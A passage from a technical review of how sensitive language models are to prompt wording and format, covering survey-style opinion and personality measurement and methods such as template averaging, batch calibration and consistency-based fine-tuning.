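The response format mattered too. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

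They describe the overall change as a move towards right-leaning libertarian views, but disagreeing with a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right, so the direction depends partly on the wording of the test's statements. The models may have been more willing to agree when they had options to choose from. Testing each statement together with its negation would help distinguish this from a change of view. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the statements were negated.

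### Option order and apparent resemblance to people

Some researchers compare a model's survey answers with those of different groups of people to find out whom the model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from a US census survey. They took the probabilities of the option letters as the model's distribution of answers and measured its preference for the letter A:

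$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $P(\text{A})$ is an average over different orders of the options. A model that responded only to the content would score zero. All the models had a substantial bias, which was especially strong in the smaller ones.

To correct for this, they averaged each option's probability over all orders, or a large sample of them. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 whatever it stands for. On a question about the respondent's sex, "female" gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, for an average of 0.5. After this correction, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

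A uniform distribution can look like agreement with a particular group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between a model's distribution $R$ and a group's distribution $C$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$\text{KL}(R \,\|\, C) = \sum_a R(a) \ln \frac{R(a)}{C(a)}.$$

If the model's answers split 50–50, the divergence is 0.005 for a group that splits 55–45 and 0.51 for one that splits 90–10. The model appears to represent the first group much better, but only because that group is almost evenly divided.

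A model has no sex or income, so evenly spread answers to a census form are hardly a fault. But the same pattern appeared in opinion surveys with thousands of questions. An earlier study had found that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or had low incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the most evenly divided.

These results concern letter probabilities. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that these probabilities often don't match the answers that instruction-tuned models write. The newest models in the study were from 2024.

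### Cultural values and personality

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used the models' written answers, reversed the direction of the four-point scale, and asked for either a number or the full text of an option.

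The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point scale, the average shifts by about this much if a third of the answers move one step in the same direction. A researcher who used only one format could therefore easily match a model to the wrong country. The comparison doesn't show that people are steadier than models, because differences between national averages don't measure how much one person's answers change with the format.

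Khan and colleagues also re-examined a study that had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not hold up when the answer options included indifference. As with the political compass, forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether opinion questions are more sensitive to prompt edits than factual ones. They used three datasets of each kind and tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but don't specify the model versions. For each item and type of edit, they calculated how often the most common answer appeared across prompt variants.

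| Edit | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

The difference is small for wording changes and larger for layout changes. A plausible reason is that opinion questions produce more close decisions.

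The figures for option order are harder to interpret. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted new labels back to the original ones, but not how they matched answers after moving the options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same content would wrongly get a low consistency score. The consistency of 0.485 on factual questions is low enough that this may have happened.

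Personality tests have similar problems. They usually measure the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, by having people rate how well short descriptions fit them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, reports that models' trait profiles change when the options have numbers instead of letters or when the scale runs backwards. Psychologists would call this poor parallel-forms reliability, meaning that supposedly interchangeable versions of a test give different scores.

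Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many Big Five questions a model was given at once, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They found a bias towards socially desirable answers, which they attribute to models inferring from the questions that someone is evaluating their personality. If so, a model's trait score depends partly on how many questions it is given at once.

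### Wording effects in people

People's answers also depend on how an interviewer asks. A well-studied example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. "Is the weather good?" tends to get more positive answers than "Is the weather good or bad?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 1999 estimate of around 10% for the effect. If that means percentage points, about 60% of respondents would agree with a view presented alone when only half would choose it over its opposite.

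The order of the options also affects answers. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. One explanation is that many respondents settle for the first satisfactory answer instead of looking for the best one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes these effects as generally modest in people. In its test of a small model, Phi-3-mini, reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1.

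Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Someone who has just answered several questions about crime may be more likely to name crime as the country's biggest problem. Order can affect models' answers too. In one study that Röttger and colleagues review, results varied substantially across 100 random orderings of the political compass statements.

### Whether models show the same biases

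The first systematic comparison with human biases covered nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions. As *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises it, the models generally didn't follow the human pattern. Training on human preferences made them less sensitive to edits that bias people and more sensitive to edits, such as typos, that usually don't change people's answers. This is a stronger objection to using models as stand-ins for people than a large wording effect would be, because models and people respond to different edits.

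Braun argues that the acquiescence part of this comparison was limited because it had only 176 questions and used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which make it unclear what "yes" means. He tested five newer models on tasks with two possible answers, mostly in English and all based on legal documents. The neutral version of each task offered both answers. The other versions asked whether the first answer was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether it disagreed with it. The table gives the percentage of English replies that amounted to choosing the first answer.

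| Model | Neutral | Yes or no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 43 |

A respondent unaffected by the phrasing would have the same number in every column. The second and third columns are lower than the first for every model, whereas acquiescence would make them higher. Most of the shifts are much larger than 10 points.

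Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", even when "no" means agreement. His counts are good evidence that the models' answers were inconsistent, but not that they prefer "no". In the last column, "no" means choosing the first answer, so a bias towards "no" should make that column higher than the "agree" column. It is higher only for GPT-4o, by about two points. A preference for early options could also have raised the first column, because the neutral question always listed the first answer first. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", and that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have such biases.

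In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found a more human-like pattern. They asked nine models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had each model answer every version of a question 25 times. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, with Llama 3.1 8B showing the largest. But people show this preference when they hear the options, and tend towards the opposite when they read them.

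Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers after an edit. When the options were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B for 50% and Llama 3.1 8B for 8%. They conclude that larger models are generally more robust, although Mistral 7B reached 68%.

Random variation between runs also counts against a model on this measure. If a model chose between two options with equal probability, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would contain the same number of each answer only about 11% of the time. The smaller models varied more between runs, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the edits may be noise.

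### What a claim about a stable view would need

To support a claim that a model favours higher taxes on the rich, a researcher should show that the model gives compatible, though not necessarily identical, answers to different wordings of the question, including a negated one, and to different orders of the options. The researcher would also need to measure the noise floor. If the claim is only that the model leans left, the variation matters only when it is large enough to change the direction of the lean, which it wasn't in the political compass results.

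A model's view should also appear in other response formats. A preference that disappears when the model can stay neutral is weak evidence of a view. Many models in Röttger and colleagues' study took a side only when instructed to. A model can also have a stable tendency to present both sides, which a forced choice would hide.

Finally, questionnaire answers should predict behaviour. A model that agrees with a statement about taxes should show the same leaning when someone asks it to summarise a budget or draft a speech without specifying a side. A high agreeableness score should predict how a model responds to a rude user. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that questionnaires designed for people fail in this respect. Khan and colleagues examined cultural preferences indirectly, by having models compare 600 pairs of cover letters that differed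 in cultural tone, and found that these preferences also depended on the format of the comparison.

Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, for example "this model tends to argue against the proposition in blog posts". Such a claim doesn't have to hold in every format, but it still has to hold when the request for a blog post is reworded. Across the ten free-text prompts, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 10.

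One objection is that this standard is too strict, because people's attitudes also depend on wording and we don't conclude that they have none. A few reversals don't prove that a model has no stable view, especially on issues where a thoughtful person would be torn. Röttger and colleagues answer that instability is "clearly much more extreme" in models, but they didn't give people the same ten wordings.

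Models and people are also difficult to compare fairly. Survey researchers usually give each wording to a different group of people and compare the averages, which doesn't show how many individuals would have changed their answers. If they gave one person all ten wordings, that person would remember the earlier answers and try to be consistent. Most of the studies of models put each question in a separate conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

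The reply is weaker for edits that don't normally affect people, such as typos, and for effects that are the opposite of those seen in people. It also doesn't justify a measurement that depends on one wording, because survey researchers don't trust a single wording with people either. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison by asking people and models to rate the same short descriptions of cases, in nearly the same words. It gives the models the rating scale in both directions, so that a preference for one end of the scale isn't mistaken for an opinion about the case.

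## Methods for making models less sensitive

Developers can reduce prompt sensitivity when they use a model or when they train it. When using a model, they can combine the results of several prompts, correct the model's output, or search for a prompt that works well. These methods leave the model unchanged, so someone has to apply them again for each new task. Training methods take more work at the start and require access to the model's weights, but users then benefit without doing anything.

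Two simple measures have only limited effects. Naming the separator in the prompt raised accuracy but did not reliably narrow its spread, and having Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering made it only slightly more robust to garbled text.

### Combining templates

In 2024, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin proposed averaging over templates. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues tested the method with five templates in *When Punctuation Matters* (2025).

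1. The software inserts the same item into each of $N$ templates and runs the model on all of them.
2. It records the probability of every permitted answer under each template.
3. It averages these probabilities and picks the answer with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i).$$

With five templates, each answer costs five times as much computing, and the method needs the model's probabilities.

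When probabilities are averaged across templates, one bad template can make the average favor the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and four templates give the correct one a probability of 0.6 while the fifth gives it 0.05. The average is 0.49, so the model gets the question wrong. A majority vote across the templates would choose the correct answer by four to one. Voting also works with models whose developers don't release probabilities.

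### Correcting for preferred answers

Batch calibration removes a model's preference for certain labels. Contextual calibration estimates this preference from an empty input such as "N/A", while batch calibration estimates it from a batch of real, unlabelled items:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \Big[\log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p(y \mid x_b)\Big].$$

The software computes each label's average log probability over the $B$ items and subtracts it from that label's log probability for the current item. This adds almost no computation, but it requires a fixed set of labels and access to their probabilities.

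Suppose a model gives three film reviews probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being positive. Without calibration, it classifies all three as positive. The log odds are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, with an average of 1.33. Subtracting the average leaves 0.87, 0.06 and −0.92, so the model now classifies the third review as negative.

Like contextual calibration, this method removes any fixed bias toward a label that a format introduces, but it can't correct the effect of a prompt edit that changes how the network processes each question.

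The method also assumes that a batch contains a reasonable mix of answers. If all three reviews really were positive, the correction would have introduced an error.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested sensitivity-aware decoding, based on the work of Lu, Schuff and Gurevych. The software replaces 15% of the input tokens with random ones, repeats this several times, and measures how much the predictions vary. It then picks the answer with the highest value of

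$$\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\,s_y,$$

where $s_y$ is the variance for answer $y$ and $\alpha$ is 0.7. Like template averaging, this takes several runs per item. As in Lu, Schuff and Gurevych's own tests, the edits can change a question's meaning, so a changed prediction may be correct.

### Searching for a better prompt

A developer can also search for a single good prompt instead of combining several. Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviews several search methods. ZOPO finds a good prompt with few queries by using a statistical model of how well different prompts perform. COPLE replaces influential words in the instruction one by one and checks the results on a small set of sample tasks. BATprompt deliberately damages the input and has the language model revise the prompt until the prompt works on the damaged input.

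The developer must repeat the search for each task, and probably for each model, since Sclar and colleagues found that good formats transfer poorly between models. A search also doesn't help people who write their own prompts.

### Five methods or four

Seleznyov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these methods. They count five methods in the preprint but four in the published abstract. Their conference poster lists the four: batch calibration, template averaging, sensitivity-aware decoding, and fine-tuning on varied formats. The baseline is ordinary prompts with solved examples. The preprint also has some results for a consistency loss, a training method described below.

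The researchers tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all released in 2024 and with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained two solved examples, and the formats were built from the same six components as in FormatSpread. For each model, they compared the spread over ten formats with and without each method, using a significance test across the 52 tasks.

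For fine-tuning they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table also gives each method's average rank by accuracy, from 1 (best) to 5, with accuracy measured by a coefficient that allows for unequal class sizes.

| Method | Model runs per answer | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Average rank | Average rank, one class at 90% |
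|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 1 | baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch calibration | 1 | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template averaging | 5 | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LoRA on varied formats | 1 | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Batch calibration did best overall. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and reduced the spread for most of them, which is further evidence that label preferences cause much of the sensitivity to separators and capitals. Template averaging also reduced the spread, but it lowered accuracy because one template sometimes performed badly and pulled the average down. Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last, at 4.3.

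Fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy, as expected, since it was the only method that learned from correct answers. But the spread fell significantly for only one of the eight models, rose for another and showed no clear change for the other six.

### When the test data change

To test batch calibration under less favourable conditions, Seleznyov and colleagues removed items from each task until one answer was correct for 90% of those left. Every method got worse, but batch calibration declined the most, and its average rank fell below that of ordinary prompting. A developer who knows roughly how common each answer is could adjust the correction, but many don't know this in advance.

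Two further experiments tested fine-tuning. The first used test formats that combined familiar separators, capitalisation and numbering styles in new ways, which made little difference to accuracy or sensitivity. This isn't strong evidence that the training generalises, because it had hardly improved robustness to begin with. The second fine-tuned the models on about 50,000 short-answer items from a different dataset, after which they were less accurate than the original models given two solved examples.

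The scoring method also had a large effect. For all eight models, accuracy varied more between formats when the model generated an answer than when the researchers ranked the options by probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 16 points with generation and 1.5 with ranking.

Hua and colleagues found the reverse, with unstable rankings and stable written answers, but the set-ups differ. Seleznyov's prompts, like FormatSpread's, include solved examples, which make ranking more reliable. Seleznyov's generated answers also had to match the expected text exactly, apart from minor clean-up, whereas Hua and colleagues used a judge. Gemma's average accuracy was 11 points lower with generation, so some of its answers may have been correct but in the wrong form. On longer mathematics answers, whether ranking-style or other decoding choices were steadier depended on the model, according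 to the poster.

### Larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two much larger models from early 2025, on ten of the tasks. They used majority voting over templates because closed models may not provide probabilities.

| Model | Average spread, one template | Average spread, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | not tested |
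| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, by at least 44% in nine of them. Average accuracy stayed almost the same.

Some of the remaining spread is probably chance. If a random 10% of answers switched between right and wrong from one format to the next, we would expect a spread of about 2.2 points with ten formats and 1,000 items. GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points isn't far above that, but on individual tasks the spread reached 8 to 10 points, which chance is unlikely to explain.

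In these results, the larger models were much less sensitive than the small ones, but size may not be the reason, because the larger models also had different training. The results don't cover any model released since early 2025.

### Training on many phrasings

Ordinary fine-tuning uses one prompt template for each task, and a model can come to depend on it. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a one-word difference between prompts lowers a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 86% to 67%. The paper's method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, varies the prompt during training.

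1. Ten language models write prompts for the task, some after seeing examples written by people and some without.
2. The researchers set aside one prompt for testing for every eight they use in training.
3. The training program picks a prompt at random, uses it for a fixed number of steps, and then picks another.

The extra work is mainly writing the prompts. Wei and colleagues tested the method with LoRA on LLaMA 3 8B, a 2024 model. The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation over the test prompts, none of which appeared in training. The middle column shows results for fine-tuning on a single prompt that ZOPO chose.

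| Benchmark | One hand-written prompt | One prompt found by search | PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 92.4 ± 2.8 | 92.5 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 0.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 89.3 ± 0.6 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 78.2 ± 8.0 | 74.8 ± 3.8 | 82.1 ± 0.8 |
| RACE, middle-school reading | 79.9 ± 6.3 | 83.5 ± 5.1 | 87.3 ± 2.2 |
| RACE, high-school reading | 81.1 ± 4.5 | 82.4 ± 4.5 | 85.2 ± 1.7 |

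The gains carried over to new phrasings, but the test was fairly easy because the same ten models wrote both the training and test prompts, and the model being tested had already trained on the task. A person's phrasing of a new task could differ much more from anything in the training data.

This also helps explain why PAFT looks so much better than the fine-tuning that Seleznyov and colleagues tested. PAFT was mainly compared with models fine-tuned on a single prompt, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding the dependence on one prompt that such training creates. Seleznyov and colleagues instead compared fine-tuned models with the original ones, which were given two solved examples. They also varied separators and capitalization, while PAFT mostly varied the wording.

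Varying the prompts in training data is also done outside research papers. NVIDIA describes a process for generating thousands of different introductions and format instructions for training data while keeping the problem the same.

### Penalising different outputs or hidden states

Training on many phrasings rewards the right answer to each one separately. A consistency loss also penalises the model directly for giving different probabilities under two equivalent prompts. The best-known version, PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning), uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

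$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's output distributions for the two prompts, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, it is about 0.09. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss for wrong answers. Each step has to process at least two versions of every item.

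An alignment loss works on hidden states instead. In a method called CoIN, the program compares an item's hidden state $h$ with the state $h^+$ of the same item in another phrasing and with the states $h^-$ of a different item that has a different answer. It then minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\cos(h,h^-)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is usually 0.05. At this temperature, with two states from the other item, the loss is 0.24 if the equivalent prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have 0.8. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.76.

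Contrastive training of this kind has reduced sensitivity in small models that act in text environments. The evidence is less favourable for general instruction tuning. Seleznyov and colleagues found that adding a consistency loss to their fine-tuning lowered accuracy and increased the spread for every model they reported.

Sadrieh's thesis includes both methods in a controlled comparison. He trained four base models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks and templates. Each dataset had 4 to 15 templates, all written by people. The main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer appears in the output in the right order.

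PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template per dataset. CoIN was steadier, but mixing all the templates at random matched or beat it.

The companion study *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) examined why. In both Llama models, PPCL made output distributions more alike on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. CoIN moved the hidden states as intended after the correct answer, where the loss applied, but had little or no effect at the end of the prompt, just before the model had to answer.

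In the thesis, Sadrieh also moved CoIN's loss to the end of the prompt. The hidden states there then separated well by meaning, but the two small models' answers became neither more accurate nor more consistent. This is direct evidence that the distance between hidden states is not the cause of prompt sensitivity, at least at that point in the network.

The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance with every method in the companion study. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Rouge-L can give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. When Sadrieh ranked the possible answers by probability instead, the gap narrowed for all four models. He argues that ranking hides sensitivity that users would notice, which is also plausible.

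The two studies disagree on how to arrange the templates during training. The thesis favours shuffling them together, while the companion study favours using one template per batch (the group of items the program processes together). Both found that putting every phrasing of an item in the same batch worked less well. Sadrieh attributes this to the phrasings pulling the model's parameters in different directions.

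### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh first measured whether some templates are simply bad or whether different items do well with different templates. He compared the gap between the best and worst template for the whole dataset with the average gap for single items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between template averages}}{\text{average gap within items}}.$$

Suppose a model gets one item right only with template A and another only with template B. Both templates score 50%, so the first gap is zero, each item's gap is 1, and $\rho = 1$. If the model gets both items right only with A, then $\rho = 0$.

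On average, $\rho$ was 54%, which Sadrieh describes as the share of per-example variability due to the interaction between template and example. It exceeded 70% on some tasks but was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every example. However, a model that made a fresh guess for each of 15 templates would have a $\rho$ close to 100%, even though no template would suit any example better than another. The 54% average measures how much a comparison of template averages misses, but does not establish that particular phrasings reliably help with particular examples.

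Choosing a better template can't fix variation of this kind, so Sadrieh looked at the training itself. In each step, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction to change each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters and two phrasings of an item give these gradients:

$$g_1 = (3,\; 2), \qquad g_2 = (3,\; -1).$$

The phrasings agree on the first parameter but have opposite signs on the second. Ordinary training uses the average, $(3,\; 0.5)$, so most of the change to the second parameter cancels out.

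In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients for at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, well below the roughly 94% expected from five phrasings with random signs. Averaging reduced the size of the gradients by about a fifth. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they mostly pointed the same way.

Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method adapts a technique for merging separately trained models.

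1. It computes one gradient per phrasing and sets the smallest 20% of entries in each to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining entries and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the entries with that sign.

Without the trimming step, the two gradients above merge into $(3,\; 2)$. The second parameter follows the first phrasing because that phrasing's gradient has the larger entry. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods need memory for a separate gradient per phrasing, although the program can split the gradients across several processors.

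On the two small models, where Sadrieh trained all the parameters, merging nearly halved the variance of an item's score across templates. This held on tasks and templates the models had not seen in training. Merging was the most accurate method on Qwen3 0.6B but somewhat less accurate than the best method on Llama 3.2 1B. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained with LoRA, the advantage disappeared. He suggests that LoRA's updates don't share a coordinate system, so merging them entry by entry doesn't work well. Model size could also be a factor, since he didn't fully fine-tune either 8-billion-parameter model.

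Merging hardly changed the gap between the best and worst templates, and it made some answers consistently wrong. Sadrieh looked at six unstable items from a test of cause and effect. After merging, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. His measure of variance covers only items that the model gets right under at least one template, so an item that becomes wrong under all of them drops out, and the average improves. The measure should therefore always be reported with accuracy.

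### Ignoring form without ignoring meaning

A model that always answered D would have a consistency loss of zero. The ordinary loss for wrong answers prevents this on the training tasks, but it can't guarantee that the model will respond to the right differences between prompts on other tasks. If the training paraphrases are written by another language model that drops a "not" from one of them, the consistency loss trains the model to ignore that word.

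Sadrieh checked his templates by hand and removed those that changed the task, such as one that turned sentence completion into topic classification. PPCL and CoIN also had to leave out templates with different expected answers. If one template asks for "yes" or "no" and another for "true" or "false", forcing their outputs to match would teach the model to disregard an instruction.

CoIN partly guards against teaching the model to ignore meaning, because it separates items with different answers even when they share a template. PPCL has no loss term for this and relies on the ordinary loss. Template averaging and voting don't change the model, but they can still produce errors if one of the templates slightly changes the question.

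Sadrieh and Seleznyov et al. both report accuracy alongside sensitivity, which would expose a model that ignored the questions altogether. Neither comparison tests whether models respond to changes in an instruction's meaning, so a model that had learned to overlook "not" in unfamiliar instructions could still score well on both measures.
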